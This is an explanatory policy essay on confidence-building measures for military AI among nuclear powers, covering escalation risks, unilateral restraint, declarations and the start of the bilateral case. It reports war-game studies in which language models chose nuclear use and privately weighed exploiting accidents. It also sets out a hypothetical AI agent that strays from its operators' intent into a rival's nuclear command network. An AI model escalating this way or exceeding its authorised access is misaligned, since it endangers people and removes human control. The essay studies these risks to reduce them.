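# Unilateral, Bilateral and Multilateral Confidence-Building Measures for Military AI Between Nuclear Powers

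## What confidence-building measures are and what risks AI adds between nuclear powers

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that help states understand each other's forces or intentions, or communicate with each other, usually without limiting the weapons they may have. They are meant to prevent a war that neither side chose. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, starting with a hotline between their leaders in June 1963, and the term entered diplomacy at the Helsinki conference of 1975. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed having them. Several of these states are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and researchers and diplomats have begun to ask whether CBMs could keep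 that from making an unintended war more likely. A state can adopt a CBM alone, agree on one with a rival, or join a larger group. Researchers disagree about which approach achieves the most, and some doubt that any of them achieves much.

### Measures that inform and treaties that limit

*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was an early attempt to apply CBMs to military AI. It distinguishes CBMs from arms control by how much states give up. Under arms control, states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons, or certain features or applications of them. New START, for example, capped American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026. CBMs involve smaller commitments, such as sharing information, giving warnings or following rules of conduct at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for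 Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adds that CBMs are voluntary, need not slow a state's adoption of AI, and do not address the underlying dispute.

The line between arms control and CBMs is not always clear. A promise never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch gives up an application of a weapon, so it looks like arms control by the CNAS definition. But keeping the promise doesn't require a state to scrap or cap anything, and most of its value lies in what a rival learns from it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz classes it as a CBM. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons as evidence of the shared interest on which CBMs depend.

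The table sorts CBMs into six kinds.

| Kind | What a state does | A military AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Says publicly what it will or will not do | The Pentagon's 2022 statement that it will keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions |
| Information exchange | Hands over facts about its forces or practices | Two militaries describe to each other how they test AI systems before fielding them |
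| Notification | Gives warning of a particular activity | A navy tells its rival before it sends autonomous vessels into a disputed strait |
| Communication | Keeps a line open for questions | An officer calls her counterpart to ask why a drone has turned towards the border |
| Rules of conduct | Follows set rules when its forces meet a rival's | An "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which Horowitz would model on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 |
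| Observation | Lets outsiders watch | Foreign officers attend a trial of an autonomous vehicle, though watching it move tells them little about its software |

Only the declaration in the first row is a real one. The rest are proposals or illustrations.

### Who has to agree

CBMs also differ in how many governments must agree to them. A state can adopt a unilateral measure alone, while a bilateral measure requires two states, as the 1963 hotline did, and a multilateral measure requires three or more to agree to or endorse it. The largest multilateral example for military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States issued in February 2023 and about sixty states have endorsed. Some kinds of CBM do not suit every format. For example, a state can make declarations or notifications on its own, but a hotline requires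 another state to take part.

Reciprocal unilateral measures fall between the unilateral and bilateral formats. For example, one government might announce that it will keep its AI agents out of a rival's early-warning networks, and the rival might respond with the same announcement a few weeks later. These are legally two separate acts, because the governments haven't negotiated or ratified a text, but in practice each side's restraint now depends on the other's. Either side can stop without breaking a promise to the other, and because they never wrote down what counts as a matching step, they may disagree about whether one of them has stopped.

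### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) do not help against a government that has decided on war. According to CNAS, Washington and Moscow both accepted during the Cold War that war might come, but they shared an interest in ensuring that any war would be a deliberate decision. That leaves two things for CBMs to address.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the other. Horowitz describes a case that AI makes easier to imagine. A navy places sensors across a chokepoint, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and uses algorithms to track a rival's missile submarines from the data. The navy considers this good tactics, but the rival sees its second-strike capability (the forces that could still retaliate after a nuclear attack) becoming a target, and so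 has a reason to use its weapons early.

Accidental escalation starts with a malfunction or an unauthorised act. The standard example is from 1983, when the Soviet Oko early-warning system falsely showed American missiles approaching. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and little tested, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had registered sunlight passing through clouds as missiles, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

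AI fits awkwardly into this pair because an autonomous system can, without malfunctioning or being ordered to, do something no commander would have wanted. This can happen when the system does exactly what its programming says in a situation its programmers never pictured.

### Where AI enters nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Public discussion of AI and NC3 tends to begin with a machine that launches the missiles. The nearest precedent is the Soviet system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it would watch for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person would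 still have controlled the launch. Researchers still dispute how the system worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

A state might have a reason to go further than that, because automation may make its nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that comes to help. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when automation would carry it out. Such a threat is ordinarily hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but automation removes the person who might decide against it.

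Still, governments disavow letting AI launch nuclear weapons more readily than any other use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that none of these statements is a formal commitment to renounce the technology. But it also thinks that concentrating on algorithms that could launch weapons is a mistake, because AI affects militaries mostly through their organisations and routines.

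AI is more likely to be used in the steps leading up to a nuclear decision. Software can search sensor data for the pattern of a missile launch, combine intelligence from many sources into one picture, or draft options for a commander. Some armies already use it routinely in these ways in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, needed twenty people to match a cell that had employed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reportedly used the same system in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. It is much less clear how far these uses have spread into nuclear forces, and Horowitz thinks it is too early for an empirical verdict. The concern remains even if a president makes the final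 decision, because that decision will be based on whatever the warning system and the list of options contain.

### Four ways AI could add to the danger

**Speed.** If AI lets armies find and hit targets faster, a government may fear losing a conventional war, or its own leadership, before it has had time to think. Horowitz warns that a government with this fear would prepare by planning to launch on warning of an attack instead of waiting for the impact, or by delegating launch authority to officers in the field. He also notes that an algorithm that detects a launch sooner gives leaders more time to decide, and that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional war going badly.

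*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence that time pressure can make a language model more likely to use nuclear weapons. Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from thirty options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The 95 percent figure that circulates for tactical use is, in the paper's main text, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations.

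That is a large jump, but it rests on only a handful of games with deadlines and a handful without. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, which Payne concedes may explain part of the difference. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, poses a stronger challenge. It describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which the AI players set their own agendas and twice found a way out, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times and let the players invent moves instead of picking from a menu, so the results do not refute Payne, but they make it hard to treat his percentages as fixed properties of a model. Both studies indicate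 that the way a task is framed can drastically change the advice a model gives, and a rival cannot know how the other side's staff framed it.

**Errors outside the conditions of training.** Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and no dataset of real nuclear attacks exists, so developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulations. CNAS warns that such systems can perform very well in a laboratory and then fail badly when real conditions differ from the training data, as they almost certainly would in a crisis. Horowitz answers that militaries want their weapons to work, test them hard, and have strong reasons to distrust an unproven algorithm, especially for nuclear warning. He adds that tired and angry humans make lethal mistakes too.

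Language models used for advice may also give different answers when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, asking every version of every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use stayed below 2 percent for every model. The inconsistency is more worrying than these averages. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear one in another. The questions were multiple choice, and no human experts took the same test, so we don't know whether their answers would have been more consistent.

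The usual safeguard is a person who checks the machine, but this has failed before. In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft with human operators in the loop. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in seven or ten seconds, then offered them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In rounds where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials.

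Training may therefore stop officers from trusting AI too much but leave them just as ready to ignore it when it is right. This evidence is only suggestive, because the cadets were not under the pressure of a watch crew facing incoming missiles, and the public sample dates from 2022, three years before the cadets took the test. Ignoring correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had correctly identified as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* summarises a workshop on nuclear decisions that found the same selectivity, with participants trusting AI when it confirmed their views and dismissing it when it did not. If that holds in a real crisis, officers who already expect an attack will be the most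 likely to dismiss a warning system's correct report that there is none.

**AI can make it harder to tell whether anyone ordered an attack.** CNAS asks whether, if an autonomous vessel fires on a patrol boat, the other side should treat that as a signal from the enemy's leaders or as an accident. Human crews raise the same question, but a human captain can understand an instruction like "defend our claims but don't start a war", and rivals know roughly what to expect of captains.

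Payne built this problem into his games. With a small probability, the software replaced a player's chosen move with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme but stopped short of it. Players also did not reliably treat accidents as misunderstandings to correct. In several private notes, they considered exploiting an accident, for instance because the rival might now think them reckless and give way.

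**AI-driven intrusion into NC3.** An attacker could target the AI itself, feeding a warning algorithm false data so that it shows a nonexistent attack or misses a real one. Puscas notes that attacking a machine-learning system generally takes less expertise than designing one. The intruder could also be an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without an operator approving each one. Such an agent may pick its own route through a network. CNAS worries that commanders cannot recall autonomous vehicles once the communication link is lost, and the same concern applies to AI agents.

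Public evidence is thinnest on the risk of attacks on command networks, and the case rests more on how militaries build those networks than on experiments. The most important feature, which Horowitz points out, is that some states run conventional and nuclear command through the same systems, so an attack with purely conventional aims can put nuclear forces at risk. He also argues that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. An intruder in a shared network directly undermines that confidence.

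### A worked crisis

States A and B both have nuclear weapons, and their warships are facing each other in disputed waters. A's cyber command has released an AI agent to map the communications of B's coastal air defences. The agent works without regular contact with its operators, because a regular signal would reveal it. It uses copied passwords to move from an air-defence server into a second military network. B uses that network to send ordinary orders to its ships and aircraft, and also to carry nuclear command traffic to its mobile missile units.

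B's monitoring software raises an alarm, and two of the links to the missile units slow down. The duty officers have perhaps ten minutes to tell their leaders whether this is an attack. If it is, the links may fail before anyone can use them.

B's officers do not know:

- whether the intruder belongs to A at all, or to a third state that would profit from a war;
- whether anyone in A ordered it into this network, or whether it found its own way there;
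- whether A realises that the network carries nuclear orders;
- whether the agent is there to spy, to disrupt B's ships and aircraft, or to cut off the missiles, since the same access would serve for all of these;
- whether A could call it back if it wanted to;
- whether the agent caused the slow links, or an ordinary fault did;
- whether the alarm is right.

A may know even less, because its operators have not heard from the agent for hours. If B asks what is going on, an official in A might have to say that he doesn't know, and B could not tell from that answer alone whether he was lying.

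Any escalation is inadvertent if A's commanders targeted the shared network because it carries conventional traffic and never considered the missiles, and accidental if the agent reached the network without their intending it. B has to choose a response without knowing which occurred. It can shut the network down, which removes the intruder but also cuts B's own line to its missiles. It can move the missile units out of their garrisons, but A's satellites will see the movement and A will have to guess the reason. It can give officers in the field the authority to launch, so that retaliation no longer depends on the network, but more people could then start a nuclear war. Or it can wait, which is the right choice if the agent is only gathering information.

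## The case for unilateral restraint

A and B could have prevented most of that crisis months earlier without each other's consent. A could have kept its AI agents out of any network that might carry nuclear orders, or designed them to stop when they lost contact with their operators. B could have moved its nuclear traffic onto its own network. Each would have been safer even if the other had done nothing. People who favour unilateral restraint think states can reduce much of the danger from military AI on their own in this way.

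### What a state gains by acting alone

The most obvious advantage of unilateral restraint is speed. A president can change the orders of his own forces in days, whereas a treaty must be negotiated and, in the United States, approved by two-thirds of the Senate. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, predicted in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that a polarised Senate would make informal initiatives a major part of arms control. The pace of AI development is another reason not to wait for a treaty. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, warned that strict rules written when militaries were just starting to use machine learning might fit badly later, or even reduce stability. She was arguing for a joint declaration by five nuclear powers, but a state can revise its own rule even more easily.

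A state acting alone can also choose a step that fits its own forces. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) point out that parallel unilateral steps let states with very different forces cooperate. For example, a state that uses the same lines for conventional and nuclear command could separate them, while a rival that already keeps them apart could publish how it tests its warning software. If the two negotiated these steps, they would have to argue about whether the concessions were equal.

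The main argument for unilateral restraint is that a state benefits from making its own warning software safe, whatever its rival does. If the software raises a false alarm, the state relying on it may start a war by mistake and then suffer the retaliation. It therefore has a selfish reason to test the software properly and keep a person in charge of it. A state gains nothing from being first to field a warning system that reports missiles that aren't there, so it has no reason to join the "race to the bottom" on safety that CNAS warned in 2021 could result if militaries cut testing short because they believe their rivals are doing so. The argument is much weaker for conventional targeting, where faster software may win battles and a state that holds back could be at a disadvantage.

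Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar argument about a more distant danger. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI so powerful that rivals fear for their survival and consider attacking first. They argue that reassuring those rivals would serve America's own interests rather than being an undue concession, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They add that at several points in the Cold War, the United States chose to shape its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

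Unilateral steps may be worth taking even if they never lead to an agreement. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar says that such steps by India or Pakistan may not lead to negotiated arrangements. She thinks their value lies in gaining time and making some behaviour predictable when tension is high.

### Osgood's GRIT

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known plan for unilateral restraint, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He based it on the idea that the two superpowers copied each other. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student audience that every Cold War move brought a matching military reaction and confirmed each side's picture of the other as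 a monster. He saw some hope in this, because rivals who respond to each other's threats might also respond to restraint.

GRIT works roughly as follows:

1. The state announces publicly, before it acts, that it intends to lower tension through a series of steps, and it names the next one.
2. It carries out that step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
3. It invites the rival to answer in some form but does not demand an answer.
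4. It continues for a considerable time, even if the rival ignores the early steps or a crisis breaks out elsewhere.
5. If the rival answers, the state takes a larger step. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds in kind and leaves the invitation open.
6. Throughout, it keeps the forces it needs to retaliate.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, quoted several more rules from the book. Osgood wanted a mix of military, scientific, economic and cultural steps. He wanted each step to surprise the opponent when it was announced, presumably so that the opponent could not prepare a reason to dismiss it. He also insisted on sincerity, because both allies and enemies would soon notice if it was missing.

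As Bunn describes the plan, each step should be small and reversible enough that the state is safe if the step fails, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, the first small steps must not weaken the state's power to retaliate. Osgood later became more cautious. His 1980 version had ten criteria and put far more weight on protecting the state that moves first, as Bidgood notes in her 2021 article *Just GRIT and Bear It*.

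GRIT calls for unilateral initiatives, not unilateral disarmament. In his 1960s essay *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz defined unilateral disarmament as dismantling a military, or at least its nuclear arsenal, quickly and completely, and an initiative as a limited step that the other side can match. He thought an initiative was genuine only if the state taking it did not demand a matching step. Such a demand would turn the initiative into an opening offer in a negotiation and give the state an excuse to stop if its rival refused.

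State A could apply this to AI. It announces a date for publishing the tests that any AI system must pass before entering its nuclear warning network, publishes them on that date, and invites State B to release something comparable. If B does, A announces that its AI agents will stay out of B's nuclear command networks and says which activities it would count as a breach. If B instead probes A's networks, A removes the intruder and postpones the second step. A has lost very little, because its submarines and missiles are as ready as before.

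In one of his 1961 examples, Osgood suggested converting the American early-warning system so that it worked in both directions, which would show Moscow that Washington did not mean to strike first.

### What a rival can learn from a gesture

Irving Louis Horowitz sympathised with unilateral initiatives but doubted the psychology behind them. He thought Cold War hostility had hardened into national positions, and that reasonable behaviour by one side would not be enough to end it. A suspicious government also has good reason to resist reassurance, since a hostile state might make friendly gestures too.

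In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A rival cannot observe this preference directly, so it has to infer it from the state's behaviour. Kydd argues that a state can demonstrate its trustworthiness through a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would hesitate to take because it would give up too much.

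A calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose B puts the chance that A is trustworthy at 40 percent. B also believes that trustworthy states make a certain gesture 90 percent of the time and that hostile states make it 30 percent of the time. Now picture 100 states like A. Forty are trustworthy, and 36 of them make the gesture. Sixty are hostile, and 18 of them make it. That gives 54 gestures, of which 36 come from trustworthy states:

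(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 67 percent

Seeing the gesture therefore raises B's estimate that A is trustworthy from 40 to 67 percent. If hostile states also make the gesture 90 percent of the time, 54 of the 60 hostile states make it, along with the 36 trustworthy ones. Trustworthy states then account for 36 of the 90 gestures, so B's estimate stays at 40 percent. A makes the same gesture in both cases, but the results differ because B has different beliefs about how often hostile states would make it.

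B can also learn from A's failure to make a gesture. With the first set of numbers, 4 trustworthy states and 42 hostile ones make no gesture, so B's estimate that A is trustworthy falls to about 9 percent if A does nothing. A state may therefore do itself real harm by refusing a step that most trustworthy states would take.

Repeating a gesture helps less than the formula predicts. If A makes a second gesture with the same rates, the formula raises B's estimate from 67 to 86 percent, but it assumes that a hostile state decides afresh each time whether to pretend. A hostile state that has already given up something small to win B's trust will probably do so again, and then the second gesture adds almost nothing. This is a good reason for GRIT's steps to grow, because a later step is informative only if a hostile state would have to give up more than it did in the earlier ones.

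GRIT and costly signalling call for different kinds of concession. Burgess and Burgess, who write about conflict resolution, advise keeping GRIT's concessions small so that little is lost if they fail. A costly signal must involve a real sacrifice for at least some of the states that might send it. A step can meet both requirements if an honest state gives up little by taking it and a hostile state gives up a lot. Osgood's two-way warning system comes close, since a state with no plan for a surprise attack loses much less by revealing its launches than a state that has one. Such steps are hard to find, and most serious reassurance requires honest states to give something up too.

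### What governments have declared

Several nuclear powers have already promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons as they adopt AI. Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 said that the country would keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer, Britain, France and the United States told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that humans would stay in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The statement was joint, but each government spoke only for its own forces and asked for nothing in return. The American Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment in October 2022.

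The British promise covers who decides, while the word "informing" extends the other two to the warnings and intelligence that reach a president, where AI is more likely to enter the process. But none of the texts specifies what the human has to do, so an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's assessment could still count as being in the loop.

In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy is in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which sets no penalty for violating it. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but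 the 118th Congress did not pass it.

The United States also published its revised policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. Scharre (2023) described it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* as the first major update since 2012. Publishing the policy is itself a unilateral CBM, because Russian and Chinese officers can read what American commanders must do before fielding an autonomous weapon. However, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options for a commander.

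China and Russia did not join the 2022 statement. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited both to make a similar one, much as GRIT recommends. China affirmed human control that November in the statement by Biden and Xi. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it had already called for human control over weapon systems in general. Russia has also affirmed human control in some form, but it made no matching statement with Biden.

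A rival assessing these promises in late 2026 should give more weight to the American statute than to the American and British policy documents. A posture review describes the policy of the administration that wrote it, and both countries have changed governing parties since 2022, so neither document is firm evidence of what today's leaders intend. The statute remains in force after an election unless Congress amends or repeals it.

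Most of these declarations are weak evidence of good intentions, close to the case in which B's estimate stays at 40 percent. Kahn wrote that human confirmation of a launch had been standard practice for decades, so committing to it would concede nothing to an adversary. A hostile government could therefore make the promise as easily as a well-intentioned one.

The promise may still be useful because it gives a state's own engineers and officers a rule to design around. The US Air Force, for example, has indicated that its B-21 bomber, which can fly without a crew, will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it. The promise also makes it harder for a government to use automation to frighten a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation made a nuclear threat more credible, but the threat works only if the rival knows about the automation, so the government would have to break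 its promise in public. The promise would not hinder a government that automated its forces in secret because it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders.

Other governments could get more out of these declarations by questioning the states that make them. China has unilaterally pledged since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and other governments often dismiss the pledge. Tong Zhao, also writing in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, would prefer that they ask Beijing about the issues on which the pledge's credibility depends. On AI, they could ask which official can stop a launch, at what point, and how many minutes that official would have to think.

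### What else a state could do alone

The most detailed unilateral proposal is about drones. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends that the United States first issue its own declaration on uncrewed ships and aircraft, timed to match similar declarations by allies and partners such as Japan and Australia, and then negotiate with China. The measures it considers include standard signals for uncrewed craft, a way to show that an operator has lost control of one, and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on them. One reason to start without China is that Beijing seems to treat military communication links as a reward for good American behaviour, so it can withhold them when they matter most, but it cannot block an American declaration. Another is that the first government to describe a problem often shapes the rules that others later adopt.

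The table compares six possible steps by how much each would disadvantage a hostile state. The judgements are rough, and the last column refers to the two cases in the calculation above.

| Step | What it would cost a hostile state | Effect on the rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Promise that a human will decide on any nuclear launch | Almost nothing if humans already decide | Stays near 40 percent |
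| Publish the tests for AI in nuclear warning | Some secrecy, though it could publish tests and then skip them | Rises a little |
| Declare that autonomous craft fire only if fired upon | Nothing until the day it wants to shoot first | Stays near 40 percent |
| Mark autonomous craft and broadcast their positions | The ability to hide them, for as long as it complies | Rises somewhat |
| Keep AI agents out of a rival's nuclear command networks | Intelligence, and a chance to disable the rival's missiles | Could approach 67 percent, if the rival can tell |
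| Move its own nuclear command onto separate networks | Money, years of work, and the protection that nuclear traffic gives to conventional command | Could approach 67 percent |

The third row shows the limits of judging every step as a signal. A navy planning a surprise attack would be willing to declare that its drones fire only if fired upon, so the declaration reveals nothing about its plans. But most of the worry about AI is about wars that neither side wants. If neither side is planning to attack, a patrol-boat captain can use the declaration to predict that the drone ahead won't shoot unless he does. Ships' navigation lights are useful for a similar reason, even though they don't show whether a ship is friendly.

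The declaration would still need careful wording, because a crew could ram a drone, jam it or haul it aboard without firing a shot. In December 2016, for example, a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. A state would have to say in advance how its craft would respond to each of these actions. The 2024 CNAS study also warns that outsiders cannot easily check what rules of engagement a drone's software contains, so the captain would have to rely on the declaration and the drone's past behaviour.

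Publishing test procedures is instead meant to weaken the competitive pressure to cut testing short. If B can read the standard that A's warning software has to meet, B has less reason to assume that A is rushing, and so less reason to rush itself. A might reasonably worry about revealing weaknesses, but it could publish the procedure, including how many simulated attacks and false alarms a system faces and who can reject it, and keep the results secret.

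### Making a pledge harder to break

The standard objection is that unilateral pledges are easy to make and that governments can drop them whenever they like. Bidgood and Revill accept much of this and list three drawbacks: the rival may not reciprocate, there is usually no agreed way to check compliance, and the flexibility that makes these pledges attractive also allows a sudden reversal. The drone declaration that CNAS recommends would even reserve the right to suspend the measures at any time.

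Advocates reply that a government can choose to make its pledge expensive to break. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts the ways of doing this into four mechanisms in its report *Decoding Intentions*:

- **Tying hands** means committing in public, so that the government pays a political price if it backs down. A national policy statement on AI is an example.
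- **Sunk costs** are costs that the government accepts from the start, such as building large facilities to test AI.
- **Installment costs** are costs that it commits to paying in the future, such as continuing verification of its AI systems.
- **Reducible costs** fall due at the start, but the government can recover them over time. An investment in AI models whose workings people can better understand is one case.

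Passing a law is the clearest way for a government to bind itself. A president can withdraw a policy statement in an afternoon, but repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress, and the debate would give rivals some warning. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress should set a legal minimum for human involvement in lethal force while the Pentagon pushes to adopt AI at "wartime speed". Such a law would be stronger than Section 1638 if it specified what the human must do and barred funding for systems that failed the requirement. But this argument works best for democracies, because rivals have less reason to be reassured by a law that a country's leader can change at will.

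Spending is better evidence of peaceful intentions when it buys something of little use to an aggressor. An aggressive military might also build a large test range, because it too wants weapons that work. Separating nuclear from conventional command is a better candidate, because a state planning to fight a conventional war under nuclear cover might prefer to keep the two entangled and dare its rival to attack them.

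A government can also show that it is keeping its word, and Bidgood and Revill advise doing so publicly whether or not the rival responds or believes it. The United States did this when it invited Soviet officials to visit former biological weapons sites after renouncing such weapons in 1969. Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival privately before any public announcement, so the step does not look like propaganda. This is in tension with Osgood's rule that a step should surprise the opponent, although a private call a few days ahead probably keeps most of the surprise. For AI, a government could let foreign officers watch a crew reject a false alarm that the software has reported as real.

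CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that governments and companies can send a powerful signal when their messages match. If a government promises caution with military AI while its main software supplier advertises faster targeting, a rival may well believe the supplier.

Bidgood and Revill also suggest that unilateral steps seem to do better once weapons development has levelled off and both sides are at a similar stage. By that standard, now is a poor time for unilateral steps on AI, because the technology is improving quickly and a government that suspects it is about to gain an advantage has little wish to give it up. The steps most likely to survive are those that sacrifice little military power, such as keeping a human in charge of launch, but these are also the least informative.

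Patell and Guest identify two reasons why even a pledge that requires a large sacrifice might fail. The first is a shift in power. A hostile government that expected AI to make it dominant could make that sacrifice now to appear restrained, wait, and break its promise once no one could punish it. The second is a change in the government's intentions. A sincere promise from one president is weak evidence of what the next will do, or of what the same president will want with far more power. For these reasons, they also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise. Many of the options they list depend on technology that does not yet exist.

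They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what the United States can do or wants to do, because such rivals need much less reassurance. Suppose B would strike first only if it thought the chance that A is trustworthy was below 30 percent, and it currently puts that chance at 25 percent. A weak signal, which trustworthy states send 90 percent of the time and hostile ones 50 percent, would raise B's estimate to 38 percent. B would still think A was probably hostile, but it would not strike first.

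Bidgood's 2021 article cites an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, that GRIT does not ensure that a state which behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the stakes are higher. The temptation to cheat grows with each round. State A might publish its test procedures for years and keep its agents out of State B's networks in peacetime, but B would still not know whether A would keep them out when those networks carried the order to fire.

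## The case for bilateral agreements

State B would learn more by negotiating with State A than by studying A's promises. It could ask which networks A's pledge covers, how A's agents will behave if they stray into one, and whom to call when that happens. A would want the same answers from B. In an agreement, each side gives up some freedom of action and in return gets a rule the other has discussed and accepted.

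### Why two governments may manage what one or sixty cannot

Two governments can limit an agreement to the encounters that worry them. Confrontations between rivals tend to happen in particular places. CNAS lists the India–Pakistan and India–China borders, the South China Sea, the Black Sea and Syria among the areas where opposing forces regularly meet without being at war. The United States and China badly need rules for autonomous ships, while India and China, whose troops face each other across the Himalayas, would benefit more from a rule about drones over mountain passes.

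Two governments can also talk in private. A serious conversation about warning software would cover how long an officer has to check an alarm and what kinds of false alarm the software has raised. A government that told this to sixty delegations would reveal weaknesses its enemies could exploit. It may refuse to tell even one rival, but in bilateral talks it can at least trade detail for detail and stop if the rival stops answering.

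Reciprocity takes the place of a court. If China sends unmarked drones past American destroyers, the United States can stop marking its own. Whether that threat works depends on how long both sides expect the agreement to last. Suppose that breaking it would bring A a single gain of 5 units, and that B's compliance is worth 1 unit to A each month. If A cheats, B stops complying for good. If the agreement has a 90 percent chance of surviving from any month to the next, A can expect this much from future months by staying honest:

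0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 units

In a bilateral agreement, B can discourage A from cheating by threatening to stop complying in return. Suppose cheating would gain A 5 units once but end an agreement worth 1 unit to A in each future period. If the agreement otherwise has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, its expected future value to A is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 units, so A does better by complying. With an 80 percent chance, the value falls to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 units, and A does better by cheating. The threat also depends on B noticing the breach, and with software it may not. Still, the threat is easier to use in a bilateral agreement than in a large group, where B often can't withdraw its compliance from A without also withdrawing it from members that kept their word.

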